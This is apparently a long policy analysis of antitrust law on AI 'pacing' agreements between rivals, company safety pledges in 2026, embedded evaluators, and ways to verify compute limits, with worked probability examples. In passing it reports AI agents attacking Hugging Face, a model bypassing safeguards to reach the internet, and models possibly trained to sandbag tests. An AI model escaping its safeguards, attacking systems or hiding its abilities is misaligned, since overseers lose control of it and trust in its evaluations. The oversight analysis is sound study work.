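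David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. This doctrine allows limits that a legitimate joint effort needs in order to work. For example, firms that jointly test their models for help with bioweapons might agree not to release any model before its test is complete. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the AI companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down instead of stressing common safety protocols that happen to delay releases.

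The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade covers only agreements, so a company may slow down alone, and others may follow if each decides independently. Conditional promises are riskier. In a stag hunt, where each firm prefers to cooperate if the others do, a commitment that takes effect once enough rivals have signed may be enough to secure cooperation, but a court could treat it as evidence of an agreement. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to an enforcement action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had outlined how a price war could end if its only rival cooperated, during a call with analysts. An AI company runs less risk if it asks the government to require all companies to pause, because American law protects lobbying even when competitors do it together.

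European Union law applies even more directly to pacing agreements. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists limits on "technical development" among the restrictions it prohibits. It also covers concerted practices, a looser kind of coordination. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission's acting competition director said the Commission doesn't need to prove a formal agreement in cases involving pricing algorithms. A restrictive agreement is still lawful if it promotes economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves substantial competition.

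The European Commission has both punished and allowed agreements between competitors to limit their products. According to Clubic, it fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. But in a decision published in 2000, it allowed makers of washing machines to stop producing their least efficient models, because the reductions in electricity use and pollution outweighed the loss of choice. A pacing agreement would hold back the best technology, as the carmakers did, but the most capable models may also be the most dangerous, so withholding them could also be compared to withdrawing the worst washing machines. Either case could therefore serve as the precedent.

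### How governments could permit restraint

American officials mostly say that existing law is enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who runs the Antitrust Division, offering a meeting to any AI company with a concern. Woodward also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. That statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates, as a pacing agreement would require. The two agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, have not replaced them.

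| Route in American law | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter or FTC opinion | The agency says whether it would object | Customers and state governments can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason, and lower damages for joint research that members have notified | Generally doesn't cover limits on members' separate research |
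| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A legal defence for actions under a supervised agreement | Needs a government sponsor and is untested for limits on AI |
| New exemption from Congress | As broad as Congress chooses | May shelter conduct unrelated to safety |
| Regulation that binds every developer | No agreement among firms is necessary | Reaches only firms under that government's authority |

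Miller, a practising lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that firms have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the competition experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the respondents, so their answers are a sample of expert arguments and not a reliable poll.

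Informal approval from officials would not give firms immunity from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices. The companies pointed out that federal officials had known of the scheme and encouraged it, but the Court held that this gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised it. By the same reasoning, a president's signature on a voluntary accord would not protect firms that used it to agree on slower development. European law excuses firms when legislation compels their conduct, but not when an authority merely encourages it.

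Firms in Europe have to assess their own agreements, but the Commission can issue guidance letters on new questions. The claim by Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that companies that want a waiver there have nobody to ask is therefore a little too strong. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has also promised to bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities can help them with pacing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*).

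A lawsuit may provide the first test. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have filed a proposed class action accusing the companies behind them of agreeing to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to July 2026. They accept that AI should slow down for safety but object to private companies arranging it among themselves. To win, they will have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives may not amount to one.

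### What the firms promised in 2026

| Date | Step | Promise | Condition | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's revised safety policy | To pause if safeguards are inadequate | Only with a significant lead over competitors | Anthropic |
| 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None, only a request to the US government | None | Nobody |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei's essay | Independent evaluators inside Anthropic | None, but limits on pace need rivals and governments | Anthropic |
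| 12 September | OpenAI's response | To admit evaluators too | None | OpenAI |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Voluntary | Each company's board |
| 30 November | Anthropic's second statement | A delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait | Longer if security is still unsatisfactory in January | Anthropic |
| 30 November | OpenAI's statement | None, but a proposal for shared limits | Common standards across the industry | Nobody yet |

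Anthropic had pledged to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. In February, Semafor reported, it dropped that pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead. The change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to carry on, but it removes the commitment in a close race, when a pause would matter most. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

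More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Fudenberg and Koh. It urges the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. These tools are meant to make it possible to slow down later, but the letter does not commit any company to doing so.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with other governments, including China's. The second step could include checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into computer systems would need certain safety certificates before further development. Holland & Knight adds that companies might also limit the compute they train with, how they structure training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Il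 Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that only the first step bound Anthropic itself. That promise is credible because admitting evaluators costs money and reduces confidentiality. The other two steps are requests that would also bind competitors.

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, but none of them committed his company to a limit on pace. Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta and others already have good reason to correct their models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for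 AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because discussing safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing on speed.

The governments that could have required pacing were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and China's leadership called it a "Cold War playbook".

Two weeks later, the heads of the largest companies signed the White House Accord. It encourages them to set up internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, cites Zuckerberg's explanation that this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. The Accord covers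 internal safety practices and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Separately, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a private standards body since July and hope to launch it by early 2027.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would start pre-training its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of development, in January instead of November. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable successors. Amodei asked Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let the government halt development of models that are too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up part of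 the lost time.

In a statement the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which the industry could raise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity depends on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces, so companies would need to agree on a test before setting a common threshold. OpenAI didn't say it would stop at a threshold if its rivals passed it.

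Some of the year's pauses had nothing to do with restraint among rivals. OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. A company that has lost control of a model has reason to stop and fix the problem whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence of restraint because Amodei said no incident had prompted it, but it was still unilateral.

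A joint pause can last longer than a unilateral one. Suppose a company is nine weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If it delays alone for six weeks, its lead shrinks to three, and a second six-week delay would put it behind. If both companies delay equally, the lead stays at nine weeks however often they repeat it. By early December, no leading developer had publicly accepted a limit on its pace that also bound a competitor.

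### The case that pacing protects the leaders

Critics argue that leading AI firms want rules because the rules would hurt their competitors more than themselves, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic would accept evaluators voluntarily and then ask governments to impose them on everyone else. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a similar complaint about audits and risk assessments, whose fixed costs large companies can absorb and small ones can't.

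*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had reached $30 billion by the spring. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would have to spend twice that each year on the same contract. It could presumably buy a smaller one, but some of the cost would be the same whatever the company's size.

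Joint safety work can also exclude competitors directly. AI Central points out that members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic consortium that searches critical infrastructure for security flaws, get access to a model that nobody else can use. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a process in which a few companies with similar commercial interests would write the rules under an antitrust waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

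A self-interested proposal can still be right, and the incidents of 2026 happened whatever Anthropic's motives are. Legislators could also reduce the burden on start-ups by applying the rules only to the largest training runs. This would answer Sacks's objection but exempt smaller models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that AI safety advocates worry about those too, especially the ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

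Whether pacing entrenches the leaders depends mostly on its form. As with caps on capacity, a uniform limit on growth preserves the leader's advantage, while a ceiling lets others catch up. Amodei's proposed waiting period is closer to a limit on growth, since it would delay everyone equally. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to a ceiling, though the company with the most money for safety work might be the first to get permission to pass them. Critics who worry about entrenchment therefore have good reason to demand ceilings. They could also ask for a public body to set the ceilings after hearing from smaller developers.

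A ceiling would not help companies that can't afford to reach it, and pacing within one country may preserve that country's lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a tension in Amodei's plan, which asks the United States to slow down while using chip controls to widen its lead over China. The plan may reduce the risk of accidents, but the chip controls would increase the concentration of power in one state.

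### More competition instead

The opposite policy is to create more rivals. Competition authorities could break up dominant companies or stop them from favouring their own products. Governments could support open models and require data centre owners to rent compute to all developers on equal terms. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, says her staff are examining the whole AI chain, from energy and cloud computing to data and models, according to Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата" AI дейност на Big Tech*. One case concerns Meta's decision to block rival chatbots from WhatsApp. Ribera also seems to regard competition as protection against AI risk (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

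Antitrust action is slow, however. The US Justice Department sued Google over its advertising technology in January 2023 and asked the court to make the company sell its ad exchange. In September 2026 the judge refused and instead imposed rules of conduct with six years of monitoring, as The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports. That ruling took more than three and a half years to reach, while in the six-actor example A passes half of all capacity in under two years. Authorities could act faster by reviewing investments before they close. According to AI Central, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, so there may be fewer independent competitors in AI than there are companies.

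Open models spread the technology faster, but running them at scale takes chips and money. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that openness is enough if the best closed models stay ahead or if only the well-funded can profit from open ones. Access to compute would address the second problem, at least for developers who can afford to rent it.

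More rivals spread power but can intensify a race. Suppose a market consists of equal firms, each with a 2 percent chance a year of causing a serious accident and a 95 percent chance of keeping a promise to pause. These numbers are invented, and the chances are independent.

| Firms | Share of each (percent) | Chance of an accident in a year (percent) | Chance that all keep the pause (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
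| 1 | 100 | 2 | 95 |
| 3 | 33 | 6 | 86 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 60 |

Stronger competition might also raise each firm's risk above 2 percent, as it does in most versions of the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. But if ten firms share the work that three did before, each may have too little compute to build the most dangerous systems. The table also leaves out the harm a sole developer could do on purpose.

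Governments could promote competition in products built on existing models, where another entrant adds little danger, and limit only the training of more capable models. *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (Prewitt, 2025) recommends keeping open models close to the leading ones "within the bounds of safety", but these bounds may exclude the models that confer the most power.

### Bargaining by producers of information

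AI developers also depend on the people whose work goes into their systems, and those people could set conditions. Vincent and his co-authors want journalists, researchers, artists and others in this position to bargain collectively with developers. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so its price in a competitive market falls towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can collect and process it on a large scale. They warn that this could end in a "capital singularity", with money, information and market power in the hands of very few actors or even one.

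Under this proposal, producers would pool the rights to their work and let a trusted organisation negotiate with AI developers for them. Besides payment, the organisation could ask for reports on how a developer uses the work or limits on what the developer builds with it. Such terms could in principle restrain a developer that no individual writer could influence.

The producers would have a free-rider problem like the one states face. Suppose ten publishers own similar archives and a developer needs any three of them. If seven publishers refuse to sell without better terms, the developer can buy from the other three, which can charge more because the seven aren't selling. The refusal works only if at least eight publishers take part, and each of the eight could then profit by leaving.

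A developer may not need any of them, because it may have copied the archives already, and a refusal today doesn't remove what earlier models learned. Prewitt, who also co-wrote the bargaining proposal, concedes that specialised data is unlikely to be critical to the best general models. He sees more promise in data that developers can't get elsewhere. His example is a national hospital system that pools its patients' records and trains its own medical model, which might outperform the leading general models in that field. This would give the country some independence in medicine, but it wouldn't stop a leading developer from growing in every other field.

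Competition law is an obstacle here too. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court-appointed work until their fees rose. Freelance writers who jointly withheld their articles could face a similar ruling. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask competition authorities to clarify the rules or create safe harbours for such groups. Even successful bargaining could favour the leading developers if only the richest can afford the licences.

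### What employees can do

Employees are harder to replace than most data, at least for now. Many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones, according to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan. Amodei confirmed part of this in his November essay. Companies don't always act on staff warnings, though. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees told management months before the Hugging Face attack that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. Management replied that the tests had to keep to the release schedule.

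An employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares, while everyone shares the benefit of safer AI. Most therefore have reason to stay and hope that somebody else will leave. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew public attention to the risks, but one resignation barely slows a company, and a researcher who moves to a competitor may speed it up. A joint refusal by staff at all the leading developers would be much more effective. American law exempts ordinary union activity from the Sherman Act, so employees may have more freedom to coordinate than their employers do. It is less clear whether labour law would protect them from dismissal if they stopped work over the pace of development rather than their pay and conditions.

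AI may also weaken employees' bargaining position. If 1,000 researchers do all of a company's research and 300 refuse to continue, the company loses 30 percent of its research capacity. If AI later does 80 percent of the work and 200 researchers do the rest, the company loses only 6 percent when 30 percent of them refuse. The loss would be larger if those refusing were the people who must approve each new training run. While the company still needs most of its employees, they could bargain to keep that approval a human task.

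## Checking compliance

Members of an agreement can respond to a breach only after they discover it, so before choosing terms they need to know what they can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides checking into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a party uses its declared computing power as it claims, and that it isn't hiding more, either in a secret data centre or through unreported use of a known one.

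The table covers six things an agreement may limit or require. The last column lists what nobody can yet verify if a capable state or company is determined to hide it.

| Subject of the term | What outsiders can see | What needs inspection | What nobody can yet verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory capacity, sales and customs records | Serial numbers and the number installed | That no large stock of smuggled or secretly made chips exists |
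| Data centres | Buildings and power lines, in satellite images | How many AI chips are inside and who uses them | That no hidden site or scattered network of chips exists |
| Training runs | Very little before a release | Logs, code and power records | That the records are complete |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Almost nothing | Research records, internal tools and staff accounts | Exactly how much the models speed up research |
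| Access granted to others | What the recipients can test themselves | Whether the leader keeps a better model | That nobody trained the model to do badly in tests |
| Profit and ownership | Published accounts and share registers | Contracts and payments between related companies | Who controls a company through private understandings |

Chips and data centres are the easiest to check because they are physical and large numbers of them are hard to hide. Even so, estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 differ by a factor of more than five. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests first excluding computers that couldn't support a large training run, then checking that the rest aren't being used for one. It uses large training runs as a proxy for dangerous development, which nobody yet understands well enough to ban directly.

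Recipients can partly check shared access themselves. In the six-actor example, F would notice at once if A cut it off, but F couldn't tell whether A was keeping a better model for itself. A windfall clause or an ownership limit would need financial auditors, since the methods Baker and his co-authors describe apply to models, data and code.

Internal use of AI models is the largest gap for an agreement about concentration of power. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes visible once unreleased models are added to the chart.

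### Measuring machines and asking people

Inspectors can compare what a data centre's chips could have computed with what its operator declares. If a site has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its declared work over 90 days accounts for only 70 percent of their capacity, the remaining 30 percent equals the capacity of 3,000 chips. At full speed, those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, 23 times the main training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Even a 2 percent gap would be enough to exceed the limit, so the measurements would have to be very accurate.

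Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers judge that cheats could probably get round the technical methods until research on them has advanced substantially. Methods that rely on people could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

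Automation weakens checks that rely on insider reports and interviews. If a secret project needs 50 people and each independently has a 2 percent chance per month of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is 64 percent. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 10 percent. An agreement could partly compensate by requiring named people to approve every large training run, which would also give inspectors someone to interview.

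### A protected processor beside the chip

Hardware-enabled guarantees would let a chip's owner prove how it has used the chip without revealing its models or data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor can read the data and instructions passing in both directions and issue digitally signed statements about them. The processors in a data centre can combine their records into a single claim, for example that a model's training took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, without disclosing the exact figure.

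A tamper-proof enclosure protects both the AI chip and the processor. If someone tries to break in, a detector wipes the secret key that the processor uses to sign statements, so the processor can no longer issue valid ones. The enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip.

The same hardware could also enforce rules, such as caps and licences. Members could change the rules by requiring a software update every three months or so. Attestation alone leaves the response to governments, whereas enforcement in hardware would work even against an actor that doesn't fear penalties. But it would also give whoever writes the rules some power over everyone's computers.

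In 2025 the complete system was still a proposal. Some chips could already encrypt data during processing and attest to their own security settings, but Petrie and colleagues noted that the versions of these features for AI chips couldn't yet cover work spread over several chips. They are confident that some form of their design is feasible, but think that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years. An early agreement would therefore have to start with seals, cameras and human inspectors.

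Even a perfect guarantee processor couldn't detect a user's intentions. If a model searches a computer system for security flaws, for instance, the processor can't distinguish a user who wants to repair them from one who wants to exploit them. It also wouldn't restrain a state that started making chips without such a processor, so inspectors would need to monitor chip factories too.

States would have to trust whoever designs, makes and updates the processor. A hidden weakness, or backdoor, could let the maker falsify statements or disable a rival's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Experts from rival states could jointly review an existing design or create a new one, with each side justifying every choice.

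Rivals who can't cooperate that closely could each supply one of two processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs didn't match. Both rivals would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, though each might build its own, with one inside the other. If A and B supplied the processors in the six-actor example, C, D, E and F would have to trust that A and B weren't colluding.

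Factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random one in every 1,000 finished devices. This would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63 percent of the time, but a batch of 100 only about 10 percent. A secret training programme would need many compromised devices, but a thief might need only one to copy a powerful model. Random tests are therefore much better at preventing a large breach of a compute cap than at preventing theft.

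### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Two months later, the companies had made these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data or some details of model design |
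| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | Covers only that run at first |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Check whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

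Anthropic has given the most access to METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Organisations on the lowest of three access tiers need Anthropic's approval before they publish anything.

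OpenAI's terms are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company offers evaluators source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which employees they speak to. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

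In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's four pilots but concludes that they give evaluators less access than employees have. None of the pilots checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps such commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

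**What access has revealed.** Outside reviewers have reached conclusions that developers didn't publish. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that gave little evidence about overall risk. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that the company's August public risk report had understated the acceleration, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The November study was separate from the embedding programme and drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data.

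A short visit reveals much less. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

**Independence.** In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the minimum conditions for independence. They said an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture doesn't appear to meet the first condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*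 reports that critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund to which all frontier companies would contribute, so that no evaluator depends on a single company.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, the dismissals may discourage others from talking. An agreement could explicitly protect employees' conversations with evaluators.

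Most of these assessments concern model safety, so they give states and other firms little evidence of whether the developer is gaining power over them. METR's study of Anthropic's pace comes closest to what they would need. The parties to an agreement could ask evaluators to report regularly on the gap between internal and released models and on how much computing power goes to research. But an American evaluator inside an American company might not reassure China, so the parties would probably have to choose the evaluators jointly.

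### How many sites to inspect

Inspectors who can't visit every site can choose some at random. If 3 of 100 declared data centres are in breach and inspectors visit 20, the chance that they miss all three is (80 × 79 × 78)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 51 percent. They therefore have about a 49 percent chance of finding at least one breach. To raise this to 90 percent, they would have to visit 54 sites.

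| Sites inspected | Chance of finding at least one of 3 breaches (percent) | Chance of finding a single breach (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 20 |
| 54 | 91 | 54 |
| 90 | 99.9 | 90 |

A cheat therefore does better to concentrate its breach at one site, though inspectors may recognise a larger operation more easily. The table assumes that inspectors recognise every breach at the sites they visit. If they recognise only half, 20 visits have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one of the three breaches.

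Better information helps more than extra visits. If power records or whistleblowers narrow the suspects to 30 sites that include all three breaches, 20 random visits among those 30 find at least one 97 percent of the time. Inspectors should still visit some of the other 70, or a cheat could learn which signals to avoid. They should also be free to revisit a site they have just inspected, because a cheat could otherwise move its work there. Inspectors also need intelligence and chip records, because random selection can't find a data centre that isn't on the list.

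### How quickly a breach must come to light

Members don't have to discover every breach immediately, but they have to discover it before the gains outweigh the eventual penalty. Let a breach yield *G* per period until the others find it and then cost *L* per period for ever, while compliance yields 0. The cheat values each period at δ times the one before, and the detection lag is *d* periods. The gains are then worth *G*(1 − δ^*d*)/(1 − δ), and the later losses are worth δ^*d* *L*/(1 − δ). The losses are at least as large as the gains, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

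δ^*d* (*G* + *L*) ≥ *G*.

With *G* = 2, *L* = 3 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 2.15 after 8 periods and 1.94 after 9, so members can tolerate a lag of up to 8 periods. If compounding has made the cheating member so strong that the others can impose a loss of only 1, they can tolerate a lag of only 3 periods. A breach may also weaken the punishment the longer it stays hidden. If *L* starts at 3 and falls by 0.25 each period, the longest tolerable lag is 5 periods.

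Hidden progress has a similar effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that races undetected keeps the lead it gains. Petrie and colleagues report that an agreement between major states could be stable if detection is fast enough to keep a defector's chance of winning at or below 75 percent. This assumes that the chance of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10 percent and that victory is worth at most about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. At those limits, if defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, racing is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01 times the existing balance of power, or about the same as keeping the agreement.

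The lag condition also gives a minimum number of inspections. Suppose there is a single breach among 100 sites, and inspectors draw a new random sample at the end of each month. With the numbers above and a period of one month, they need to visit 8 sites a month when *L* is 3, but 23 when *L* is 1. At 8 visits a month, they take 12.5 months on average to find the breach, which is longer than the fixed lag of 8 months that members could tolerate. The inspections still deter cheating because the cheat risks being discovered early.

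### False alarms and secrets

Inspectors may also accuse a member that has kept its promises. Suppose they check all 100 sites with a test that flags 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant sites. If 3 sites are in breach, the test produces on average 2.7 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly two thirds of the alarms are false. If members punished every alarm, they could destroy an agreement that almost everyone was keeping.

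A second, independent test of the flagged sites would leave about 2.4 correct alarms and 0.2 false ones. But it would raise the chance of missing a given breach from 10 to 19 percent and delay detection. Members could save time by freezing the suspicious training run after the first alarm and deciding on penalties after the second. A wrong accusation would then delay the accused's training run, and the members could compensate the accused for the delay.

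**Commercial secrets** make findings hard for others to check. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the company's acceleration, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster". The concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to rely on METR's judgment.

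The parties could let a small group of vetted inspectors from several members see the full evidence and publish only their conclusion. Evaluators already have ways to handle confidential evidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and the strictest keeps information from most of METR's own staff.

**Military secrets** are harder to accommodate because governments may want to exempt whole sites. If a state hides a breach at an exempt data centre, inspectors won't find it however many other sites they visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment but must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. An AI agreement could similarly let a state hide its models while inspectors count chips and measure power at the edge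 of the site. Inspectors could then verify a cap on total compute, but they would learn much less about what the chips are doing.

### When counting compute stops working

An inspector who tracked only training compute would have missed Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and its researchers thought the main cause was probably the use of AI in AI research.

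Algorithmic progress could also make dangerous training too small to find. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for uses of thousands of chips over several months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given training run falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run that now needs 9,000 chips for three months would need 1,000 chips after two years and about 110 after four. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would then have to watch many more sites, including universities and ordinary businesses that pose no threat.

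Tests of what models can do would depend less on compute, but a developer might train a model to hide its abilities. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that can withstand this is a very difficult open problem. Inspectors could examine the training records for signs of deception, though that is hard without exposing the developer's secrets.

A cap on total compute would remain useful for longer than a limit on single training runs, because large stocks of chips are easier to find than one small run. The parties could pair the cap with regular reports on research speed from embedded evaluators, and lower the cap if the reports showed that firms were achieving much more with the same chips.

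## Making breaches costly

After members confirm a breach, they still have to agree on a penalty. An offender whose advantage compounds grows stronger while they argue, so a month spent deciding does as much harm as a month's delay in detecting the breach.

Suppose the six actors have agreed to hold growth to 30 percent a year, and A goes back to 60 percent. The other five can respond with a trade embargo that costs A a quarter as much capacity as they have between them. (The quarter is invented.)

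| Months before the embargo | Capacity A gains from the breach | Capacity A loses in the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 22.2 |
| 24 | 34.8 | 25.4 |

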